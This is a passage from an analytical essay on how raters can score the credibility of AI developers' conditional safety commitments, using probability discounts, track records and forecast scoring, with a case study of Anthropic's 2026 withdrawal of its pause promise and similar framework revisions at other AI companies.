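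#### Whether the commitment lasts

The result depends heavily on the two-year wait. If the capability took four years to arrive, $s$ for A would fall to about 0.41 and A would score 3.82, behind C. With these figures, A stays ahead of C only if the capability arrives within about 3.1 years. A distant trigger earns less credit than a near one, even with identical wording, because the company has more time to change its mind.

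A rater can check the 20% against the history of real frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Added up across the revisions, the earlier versions contained 536 commitments, and the companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (43%) in the next version. Some companies revise more than once a year. At xAI, the shares in three successive revisions between February 2025 and June 2026 were 40%, 2% and 50%. If each revision affected commitments at random, a typical commitment had about a 29% chance of getting through all three without any of these changes. A 20% yearly rate would have given it about a 74% chance over the same period.

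These figures make A look optimistic, but that is partly because Zhu counts a commitment as weaker even after a small cut, such as dropping one item from a list of things the company will test. The company might still have to make nearly the whole response. The twelve revisions also leave out five that Anthropic published with marked-up changes. Zhu traced one of those separately and found that Anthropic had weakened only 4 of 61 commitments. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person coded independently, although the models mostly agreed on which commitments had become weaker.

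The changes that matter for scoring are those that would let the company avoid the response. A rater could set $s$ by counting only these, and lower $V$ for smaller changes when they happen. Even this narrower count is discouraging for promises to pause, since four leading developers have already weakened theirs.

#### Whether the company declares the trigger

The evidence for $d$ is thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks commonly require a first round of capability tests before any safeguards, followed by a check of the remaining risk. If the first round misses the capability, the company may never reach the later steps. Precautionary cases count as declarations for $d$ because the company applied the promised safeguards.

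The 0.8 is a guess. A rater could improve on it by checking how often outside evaluators have agreed with the developer's past findings and by asking how the developer handles weak elicitation. If embedded evaluators persuaded the rater to raise A's $d$ to 0.95, A's score would rise to 4.52.

#### Whether the company responds

To estimate $k$ from a short record, a rater can use a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. It has two parameters, which work like running counts of promises kept and promises broken. The rater chooses starting values, called a prior, and adds one to the relevant parameter for each new case. Starting from Beta(2,2), the estimate after $r$ comparable promises kept and $b$ broken is

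$$k = \frac{2 + r}{4 + r + b}.$$

With no cases, the estimate is 0.5. A has kept three comparable promises and broken one, which gives Beta(5,3) and a mean of $5/8 = 0.625$. B has kept four and broken none, which gives $6/8 = 0.75$. B's estimate stays below 1 despite its perfect record because four cases are too few to rule out a breach.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this method for rating online sellers. It starts from Beta(1,1), which treats every value as equally plausible, so a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets 0.8. This prior would raise A's $k$ to 0.67 and its score to 4.37.

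They also describe how such a record can mislead. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. An AI company can create the same false impression without fraud by keeping easy promises.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to high-value transactions and letting old evidence fade. Suppose A's three kept promises cost it little, so that each counts as only 0.2 of a case. The broken one was also inexpensive, but the rater counts it in full, because breaking a cheap promise reveals more than keeping one. A's estimate becomes

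$$k = \frac{2 + 0.6}{4 + 0.6 + 1} \approx 0.46,$$

and its score falls to 3.95, just behind C.

### How secure the ranking is

A's lead over C is uncertain even with equal weights. The middle 90% of Beta(5,3) runs from about 0.34 to 0.87. If $s$ and $d$ stay fixed, this puts A's score between about 3.7 and 4.8, a range that includes C's score of 4. A beats C if $k$ is above 0.49, which has a probability of about 79% under this distribution.

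A's rank below B is much more certain, because A would need a $k$ of about 0.97 to catch up. B's 90% interval is 4.81 to 5.11. Only one point of B's score depends on its $k$, so even a large error in that $k$ hardly changes B's total.

A rater who doesn't want to estimate a discount for each company can apply the same discount $q$ to all of them. A then scores $3 + 4q$, B scores $4.5 + q$ and C stays at 4. A passes C when $q$ reaches 0.25 and passes B when it reaches 0.5. Publishing these two crossing points may be more useful than publishing a score, because readers can use them without agreeing on whether $q$ is 0.32 or 0.37. Readers who think companies keep fewer than a quarter of such promises would rank A last, and those who expect companies to keep more than half would rank it first.

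### A coarser method from climate policy

Climate researchers faced the same problem with countries that promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to net zero decades from now. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, published in Science in 2023, sorted the promises into grades without giving any of them a probability. They asked three questions about each target:

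- Is it legally binding?
- Does the country have a credible plan for carrying it out?
- Will the country's current policies bring emissions down over the next decade?

A target that did well on all three criteria was graded "higher confidence". The European Union's target got this grade because the EU has a law and a plan, and its projected emissions for 2030 are below those of 2020. The other targets, about 90% of the total, were graded "lower" or "much lower" confidence. According to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate targets*, only 12 of 35 net-zero policies were legally binding.

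The researchers then projected global warming several times, adding less credible promises at each step:

| Promises included | Median projected warming |
|---|---|
| None, only current policies | 2.6°C |
| Higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Lower-confidence targets as well | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for the next decade | 1.7°C |

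The first four figures are for the year 2100 and the last is the peak during the century. Assuming every promise is kept lowers projected warming by about 0.9°C, but the most credible net-zero targets account for only 0.2°C of that. The largest drop, from 2.4°C to 2.0°C, comes from adding targets the researchers have less confidence in.

A scorecard could do the same. For an if-then commitment, the three questions might be whether a law or contract penalizes a breach, whether the company has a plan with named staff, and whether it is already building the safeguards. Suppose one of A's four points passes all three tests, two get lower confidence and one gets much lower confidence. A's total would rise from 3 to 4 with the first group, to 6 with the second and to 7 with the third. If B's single point passes all the tests, B has 5.5 throughout. A ties with C when only the most credible promises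 count, and passes B when the second group is added.

This method is easier to defend than a $k$ of 0.625, because outsiders can check the answers to the three questions. But every promise in a group counts fully or not at all, so a commitment that narrowly fails one test gets the same treatment as one that fails it badly. The tests are also only indirect evidence that a commitment will be kept, as Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge when they write that neither a law nor a plan guarantees that a country will reach its target.

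They also defend promises with low credibility. Countries set targets before they carry them out, and a target that a country was certain to reach anyway would add no ambition. The same applies to AI developers, and a rater who discounts too harshly will encourage them to promise only what they have already done. The discount formula can still give more credit to an ambitious promise, since a commitment worth 4 points with a 30% chance of being kept earns more than one worth 1 point with a 90% chance.

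### Too few cases

One objection to the Beta estimate is that it rests on only four promises. Banks have a similar problem when they lend to very safe borrowers, who almost never default. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) quotes the international banking rule for such cases: where methods and data are less satisfactory, "the margin of conservatism must be larger".

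A rater can add a margin by replacing the best estimate with a cautious one. In Tasche's example, one of 1,000 borrowers defaults, so the observed rate is 0.1%. The upper bound on the default rate is 0.27% at 75% confidence and 0.47% at 95% confidence. A rater could likewise score A using a value from the low end of its distribution for $k$. There is a 75% chance that $k$ exceeds about 0.51, and using that value gives A a score of 4.05. Using the value that $k$ has a 95% chance of exceeding gives A a score of 3.70. The confidence level therefore determines whether A beats C, and the rater should announce it before looking at any company's results.

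Tasche finds that a neutral prior and a more conservative one give similar results in practice. That is reassuring for a bank with 1,000 borrowers, but A has only four cases, and the neutral prior gives a $k$ of 0.67 while the conservative one gives 0.6. Those cases may also not be independent. If the same executive made all four decisions in one good year, the rater learns less from them than from four independent decisions.

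A rater can get more data by pooling records. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche use defaults in riskier grades to help produce a deliberately cautious estimate of risk for the safest borrowers, none of whom has defaulted. Similarly, a rater could set the prior from how well all AI companies have kept comparable promises, then adjust the estimate for each company's own record.

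The choice of prior matters because it can reward copying. Suppose C copies A's commitments, and the rater gives C the same $s$ and $d$ as A. With no record of comparable promises, C gets a $k$ of 0.5 from the Beta(2,2) prior. Its score rises from 4 to 5.02, ahead of B, although it has changed only its website. With a Beta(1,3) prior, which has a mean of 0.25, the score would rise only to 4.51. A company without named staff, a budget or any work on the safeguards probably deserves a prior at least that low. The discount reduces the benefit of copying compared with full credit, but doesn't eliminate it.

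### Which promises are comparable

The estimate of $k$ also depends on which earlier promises the rater considers comparable. Wang and colleagues provide several candidates from a single set of promises to the White House. The table shows A's score if the rater uses each figure as $k$:

| Comparison group | Figure used for $k$ | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's overall score | 83% | 4.70 |
| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% | 4.41 |
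| All sixteen companies (the abstract's figure) | 52% | 4.06 |
| Promises to protect model weights | 17% | 3.35 |

All four choices are defensible. The first three put A ahead of C, and the last puts A well behind. Protecting model weights is probably the closest match for an expensive safeguard, but its low score may partly reflect secrecy.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A probability can change depending on how one classifies the case, and there may be no single correct classification. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. A rater therefore can't avoid it by calling $k$ a personal judgment.

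*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across the whole set, though not to settle any individual case. This is some help to a rater with hundreds of commitments to assess. If companies keep about 60% of the promises scored at 0.6, the method is working, even if people can still dispute the figure for A. In the meantime, the rater should publish A's score under two or three reasonable comparison groups.

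### False precision

The score of 4.28 depends on at least four guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. Small errors in the same direction compound when a rater multiplies the estimates. If A's true values of $s$, $d$ and $k$ are each 10% lower than the estimates, the discount is 0.23 instead of 0.32 and A scores 3.93. If each is 10% higher, A scores 4.70.

The simple rules also contain probabilities, so a rater can't avoid probabilities by using them. Full credit amounts to a discount of 1, no credit to 0, and the midpoint of a range to 0.5 for every company. A rater who considers 0.32 too uncertain to publish should be at least as uneasy about those numbers. It is better to round the score, print the interval next to it and describe A and C as too close to separate.

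### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula could count the same fact more than once. A vague trigger might lose a company points for wording, which lowers $V$, and might also persuade the rater to lower $d$. If the rater takes off 20% each time, the company loses 36% in total. Jøsang and Ismail warn against this double counting in their own system, which requires the pieces of evidence it combines to be independent.

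A rater using SaferAI's scores could easily count governance twice, by taking a framework's total as $V$ and then lowering $k$ for weak governance. Stelling and colleagues already give governance a quarter of the weight in that total. Leaving governance out of $V$ changes Anthropic's mark from 34% to 29% and Google DeepMind's from 20% to 23%. Anthropic would then benefit from its stronger governance through $k$.

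A rater can avoid most of the overlap by deciding beforehand where each kind of evidence goes. The rater should count the strictness of the response and any competitor clause in $V$, test quality and outside access in $d$, and penalties, preparation and past conduct in $k$. If $d$ already reflects how hard the trigger is to recognize, $V$ should exclude the marks for how the trigger and test are worded.

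Some evidence can count toward two factors. A board veto over changes to the framework makes the framework less likely to be weakened, which raises $s$. A separate veto over releases makes it harder for executives to ignore the trigger, which raises $k$. Weakening the framework and ignoring the trigger are different events, so a company with both vetoes should get a higher value for both factors.

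### Scoring the rater's own forecasts

A rater who publishes probabilities can be wrong in public, which gives readers a way to judge the rater. For a commitment by A, the rater could publish three forecasts:

- There is an 80% chance that the clause will be at least as strong a year from now.
- If a model has the capability by then, there is an 80% chance that A will declare it within 30 days.
- If A declares it, there is a 62.5% chance that A will carry out the response on time.

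Each forecast should name the version of the framework, the date and the evidence that would settle it, and someone other than the rater should decide the outcome. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the clause survives the year, the rater's 80% scores 0.04, and if A weakens it, the forecast scores 0.64. Suppose that over many such clauses 80% survive. The rater who said 80% will average 0.16. Someone who always said 50% would average 0.25, and someone who assumed, like a believer in full credit, that every clause would survive would average 0.20. Raters with different methods could therefore compete on the same commitments.

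People have already made forecasts like these on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. It drew 52 forecasters and resolved in January 2025 as "No" for all three companies. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (Metaculus, 2024) asked whether any of the three would stop all its large training runs for safety reasons by the end of 2025. The community forecast fell from 2.5%, when 85 people had taken part, to 0.1%, when 129 had.

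Neither question measures $k$, because a company that never reached a trigger and a company that reached one and carried on would both count as "No". To learn about $k$, forecasters need a conditional question, which is cancelled if the trigger never arrives. Most conditional questions about halting development will probably be cancelled for some time, so a rater's record on $k$ will build up slowly.

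Forecasts of $s$ can be scored every year, but they yield fewer independent results than there are clauses. In Zhu's data, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of 69 commitments in a single revision, so a rater who had forecast all 69 would mostly have been tested on one decision. Someone scoring ten clauses at each of twelve companies should treat the results as closer to 12 tests than to 120.

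The forecasts of $d$ have a worse problem, because if a model has the capability and neither the company nor anyone else notices, nobody will ever mark the forecast as wrong. The cases that are settled will therefore make developers look better at recognizing triggers than they are. Independent tests of released models would find some of the capabilities that developers missed, perhaps a year or more late, so the rater should leave these forecasts open to correction.

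Companies will also read the forecasts. If A's board learns that a rater gives the company a 62.5% chance of responding, it may set aside a budget or rehearse a halt to raise the figure. The original forecast would then turn out too pessimistic, partly because the rater had published it. The rater can update the forecast whenever the evidence changes and keep every earlier version, so that readers can score what the rater believed on each date.

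## Rescoring a commitment that is weakened before it is tested

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having had to keep it. A rater who gave points for the promise has to decide what that credit was worth and how much to trust the commitments Anthropic still makes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also weakened parts of their frameworks since the start of 2025, in some cases without explaining why.

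### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic called its original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If its models reached the abilities tied to the next AI Safety Level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would stop until they were.

The promise always had an exception. As Williams and Freund recount, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made loosening them much easier. It required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. A rater who compared the two versions could have lowered the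 promise's score long before Anthropic dropped it.

Under Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. The new version divides the old requirements into commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

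The revision also removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had just found hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the next higher threshold, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

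The revisions since then, up to version 3.4 in December 2026, have left Anthropic's promises to delay dependent on its rivals.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

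This mattered because Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. An uncertain finding made a weak case for action, and governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Anthropic also doubted that a company could build the later safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It added that the policy was always supposed to be "a living document".

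Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would see an opportunity and the world could end up less safe. He believes Anthropic would have had to pause, potentially for years, to build the security its later thresholds seemed to require within about two years. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but doubts anyone can describe them well enough in advance to bind a company to pausing.

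Karnofsky also says that a large voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies and that he always expected major revisions. This is a little hard to reconcile with his 2024 definition of an if-then commitment, which included a delay, although he suggested a competitor clause even then.

### The critics' case

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's right to revise the policy is not a sufficient defense, because Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. He quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied by quoting the policy, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger has since said that he was explaining the conditions for a pause, not promising that they would never change.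 Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic in the AI safety community, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

Mowshowitz argues that people relied on these assurances and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder between companies and with governments. He sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made career decisions on that basis. Anthropic later did push the frontier, and people then heard that it had never promised not to.

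Not all the critics are asking Anthropic to restore the promise. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. A rater can likewise judge that a company was right to drop a promise and that doing so gave outsiders a reason to trust its next one less.

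Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they consider the best option. They worry that other companies will drop their promises too, without copying Anthropic's new Risk Reports and roadmap. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

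### What the earlier credit was worth

The promise did some good while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop the classifiers that now block dangerous requests. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but outsiders can test the classifiers.

The promise was much less useful as a forecast that Anthropic would pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market was at roughly 0%. That is partly because the commitment no longer existed, so the market is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the policy.

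Raters could have split the credit between these two benefits, giving some for the preparation that the promise encouraged and the rest for the pause itself. A rater who had done this would have little to take back from the first part, but the second part rewarded something Anthropic never had to do.

### Changes at the other four companies

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, which let the researchers compare versions. The table includes those comparisons, along with changes at OpenAI and Meta.

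| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first framework to April 2025 | A dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk | No such effort; OpenAI may adjust requirements because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three councils that review its plans; gives twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of faster AI research | An "appropriate governance function"; faster than "historical rates" |
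| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards; xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications; it "may notify" law enforcement |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | Stop development if safeguards fail, for models that "uniquely enable" a threat | Continue only if risks are "within acceptable levels", for a wider group of models |

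Some of these changes are only a few words long but make a breach much harder to prove. Once Google DeepMind removed the years 2020–2024, outsiders had no baseline for deciding whether AI had sped up research enough to reach the threshold. In the same revision, Google DeepMind added its provision for comparing its own risk with that of competitors.

Meta's revision is harder to classify because it widened the trigger while making the response less definite. Meta's old promise to stop covered only models that uniquely enabled an attack. The new Critical level also covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

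Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. They note that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. This matters most when the change comes shortly before an important release. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as evidence that a company can explain its changes publicly.

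### Harsh comments and a higher grade

Reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index harshly criticized the retreat. One wrote that Anthropic's decision "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also said Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and objected that all the developers excuse themselves from strict application when competitors don't follow similar practices. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

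Anthropic's framework grade nevertheless rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to B- in the summer one, while its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, so part of the change may come from having different graders. Leniency towards AI companies is an unlikely explanation, since Axios notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI.

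The institute's grading scale is a more likely cause. A framework earns a B if it covers the main risks with "defined thresholds and oversight" and has only minor gaps, and a C if it is basic and lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. Neither description mentions what the company promised in the previous version. A reviewer who followed the scale could praise the new Risk Reports, criticize the loss of the earlier promise, and still give a higher grade than before.

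SaferAI also grades the current text. It lowered xAI's marks for outside verification and for sharing information because the new wording was weaker, but it did not deduct marks for the lack of an explanation.

### Four rules tested on two cases

A rater can respond to a weakened commitment using at least four rules, which Developer A from the earlier examples can illustrate. A has 3 points for practice and 4 points of face-value credit. The rater multiplies the face-value credit by a discount of 0.32, so A's total score is 4.28. Suppose A now removes a clause worth 1 face-value point. The other 3 face-value points concern capabilities that are still two years away.

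In the first case, A is correcting a bad threshold. As with Anthropic's 2023 rule on autonomous replication, further research shows that models at this level don't need the strict safeguards A promised, so A replaces the requirement with a checkpoint for more testing and publishes its evidence.

In the second case, A retreats from a promise to halt development. As its newest model approaches the trigger, A deletes the promise because its rivals are not stopping.

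#### Score only the current text

A loses the credit for the missing clause, so its score falls to $3 + 3 \times 0.32 = 3.96$ in both cases. This rule is simple, treats every company alike, and scores the clause itself correctly, since a promise that no longer exists can't earn credit. But a reader who sees 3.96 can't tell whether A learned something about its models or backed out of an expensive obligation.

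#### Subtract points for unexplained weakening

Suppose the rater deducts half a point when a company weakens a commitment without explaining why. The correction still scores 3.96. A silent retreat scores 3.46, but A can bring its score back to 3.96 by publishing a few paragraphs about competition.

This rule therefore works well against silent edits but poorly against retreats that a company defends in public. A rater could improve it by checking whether the company's explanation addresses the danger itself. Evidence that a model is less dangerous than the company feared supports treating the change as a correction. An argument that the safeguards cost too much, or that rivals won't adopt them, may be sound, but it is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

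The law already provides a minimum standard. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. If a company omits the justification or the changelog, the rater has a clear reason to deduct points.

#### Lower the durability estimate for the remaining commitments

The third rule changes $s$, the chance that a commitment is still in force when the capability arrives. A's estimate assumed a 20% chance of weakening each year. Suppose this figure carries as much weight as ten years of experience, two with a retreat and eight without. Another year with a retreat makes it three out of eleven, or about 27%. The chance of lasting two years falls from 0.64 to

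$$s = \left(\tfrac{8}{11}\right)^2 \approx 0.53,$$

and A's score becomes

$$3 + 3 \times 0.53 \times 0.8 \times 0.625 \approx 3.79.$$

The rater does not count the correction as a retreat, so A keeps its 3.96 in that case. Of the first three rules, only this one distinguishes the two cases even when A explains itself well. The rater should count a revision once, however many clauses it affects.

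The size of the adjustment should vary across the remaining commitments. A company that abandons a promise to halt has shown that it may give up other burdensome promises, but it may still publish its reports on time. A company that has removed the promises it couldn't keep may also be left with ones it can, as Anthropic says of its "more realistic" new commitments. If so, $s$ for those commitments should go up, but a rater should probably wait for evidence before raising it, because the company would have made similar assurances about the old promises.

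#### Correct past scores in public

The fourth rule changes the record but not the current score, and the two cases need different corrections. When A replaces its bad threshold, the rater learns that the clause never offered much protection. Its face value was too high from the start, so the rater should restate the earlier score of 4.28 as 3.96.

After A withdraws the promise, the old face value still looks right, because the promise would have been valuable if A had kept it. The discount also allowed for a good chance that A would not keep it. The rater should leave the 4.28 in place, note that A withdrew the promise untested, and record as wrong its forecast that the clause would survive. A rater who gave full credit has a larger error to report, because it treated the promise as certain.

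| Rule | Correction | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Current text only | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Half a point off if unexplained | 3.96 | 3.96 with reasons, 3.46 without |
| Lower durability for the rest | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Correct past scores | Restate 4.28 as 3.96 | Keep 4.28 and record a failed forecast |

Together, the first, third and fourth rules handle both cases sensibly. Adding the second helps with silent changes, and that rule may be the best option for a rater such as SaferAI if it grades only text and has no durability estimate to adjust.

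### Applying the rules to Anthropic

Anthropic's revision doesn't fit either case perfectly. In its favor, Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, published long explanations, and made the revision before reaching the levels that would have required the most expensive safeguards. It also complained that the thresholds were ambiguous, which is the kind of problem that ought to be corrected.

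But ambiguity would have been a reason to write better thresholds and keep the promise to pause. Anthropic still recommends the stronger safeguards to the whole industry, so it evidently doesn't believe that models at those levels are safe without them, but it is no longer willing to adopt them alone. It also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, and the affirmative case that went with it, when it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. On balance the change is a retreat, although Anthropic was unusually candid about it.

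A rater should therefore remove all credit for the old promise to pause and lower the durability scores of Anthropic's other expensive commitments, including its conditional promises to delay. Its promises to publish Risk Reports and keep its ASL-3 protections need a much smaller adjustment, if any. The change to the pause promise calls for no deduction for silence. A small deduction would be fair for removing radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, because Anthropic didn't explain why and left readers to guess. Williams and Freund suspect that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

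### Penalties and the incentive to promise less

Companies will notice if they lose points for withdrawing a promise, and some may decide not to make promises at all. Whether the penalty has this effect depends on its size. Publishing the promise to halt earns A 0.32 points, and A has a 36% chance of weakening it within two years. If backing out carries a half-point deduction, A's expected loss is 0.18, so it still gains by publishing. With a full-point deduction, the expected loss is 0.36, and A would do better not to publish. A company with a 70% chance of backing out would expect to lose 0.35 points even with the half-point deduction, slightly more than the 0.32 it would gain. Deterring that company is a good result, because a rater would rather not have its promise.

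Lowering durability is safer than deducting points because it can't leave A with a lower score than if it had promised nothing. It can reduce the credit for A's commitments to zero, but A keeps the 3 points it has earned through practice.

A more serious danger is that companies will formally keep their promises but weaken what they require. Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels to be easy to achieve, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. If a rater punishes an open withdrawal more than a quiet redefinition, the next company in this position may choose the redefinition. Raters need to compare each new version of a policy with the old one line by line, and a company that hides a change should lose more points than one that announces it.

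Companies should also be able to recover from a retreat. In the example, each year without another retreat adds a good year to A's record, so after four such years the estimate would be three retreats in fifteen years, or 20% again. Similarly, Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause significantly hurts the company. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November 2026, is probably too short to qualify.
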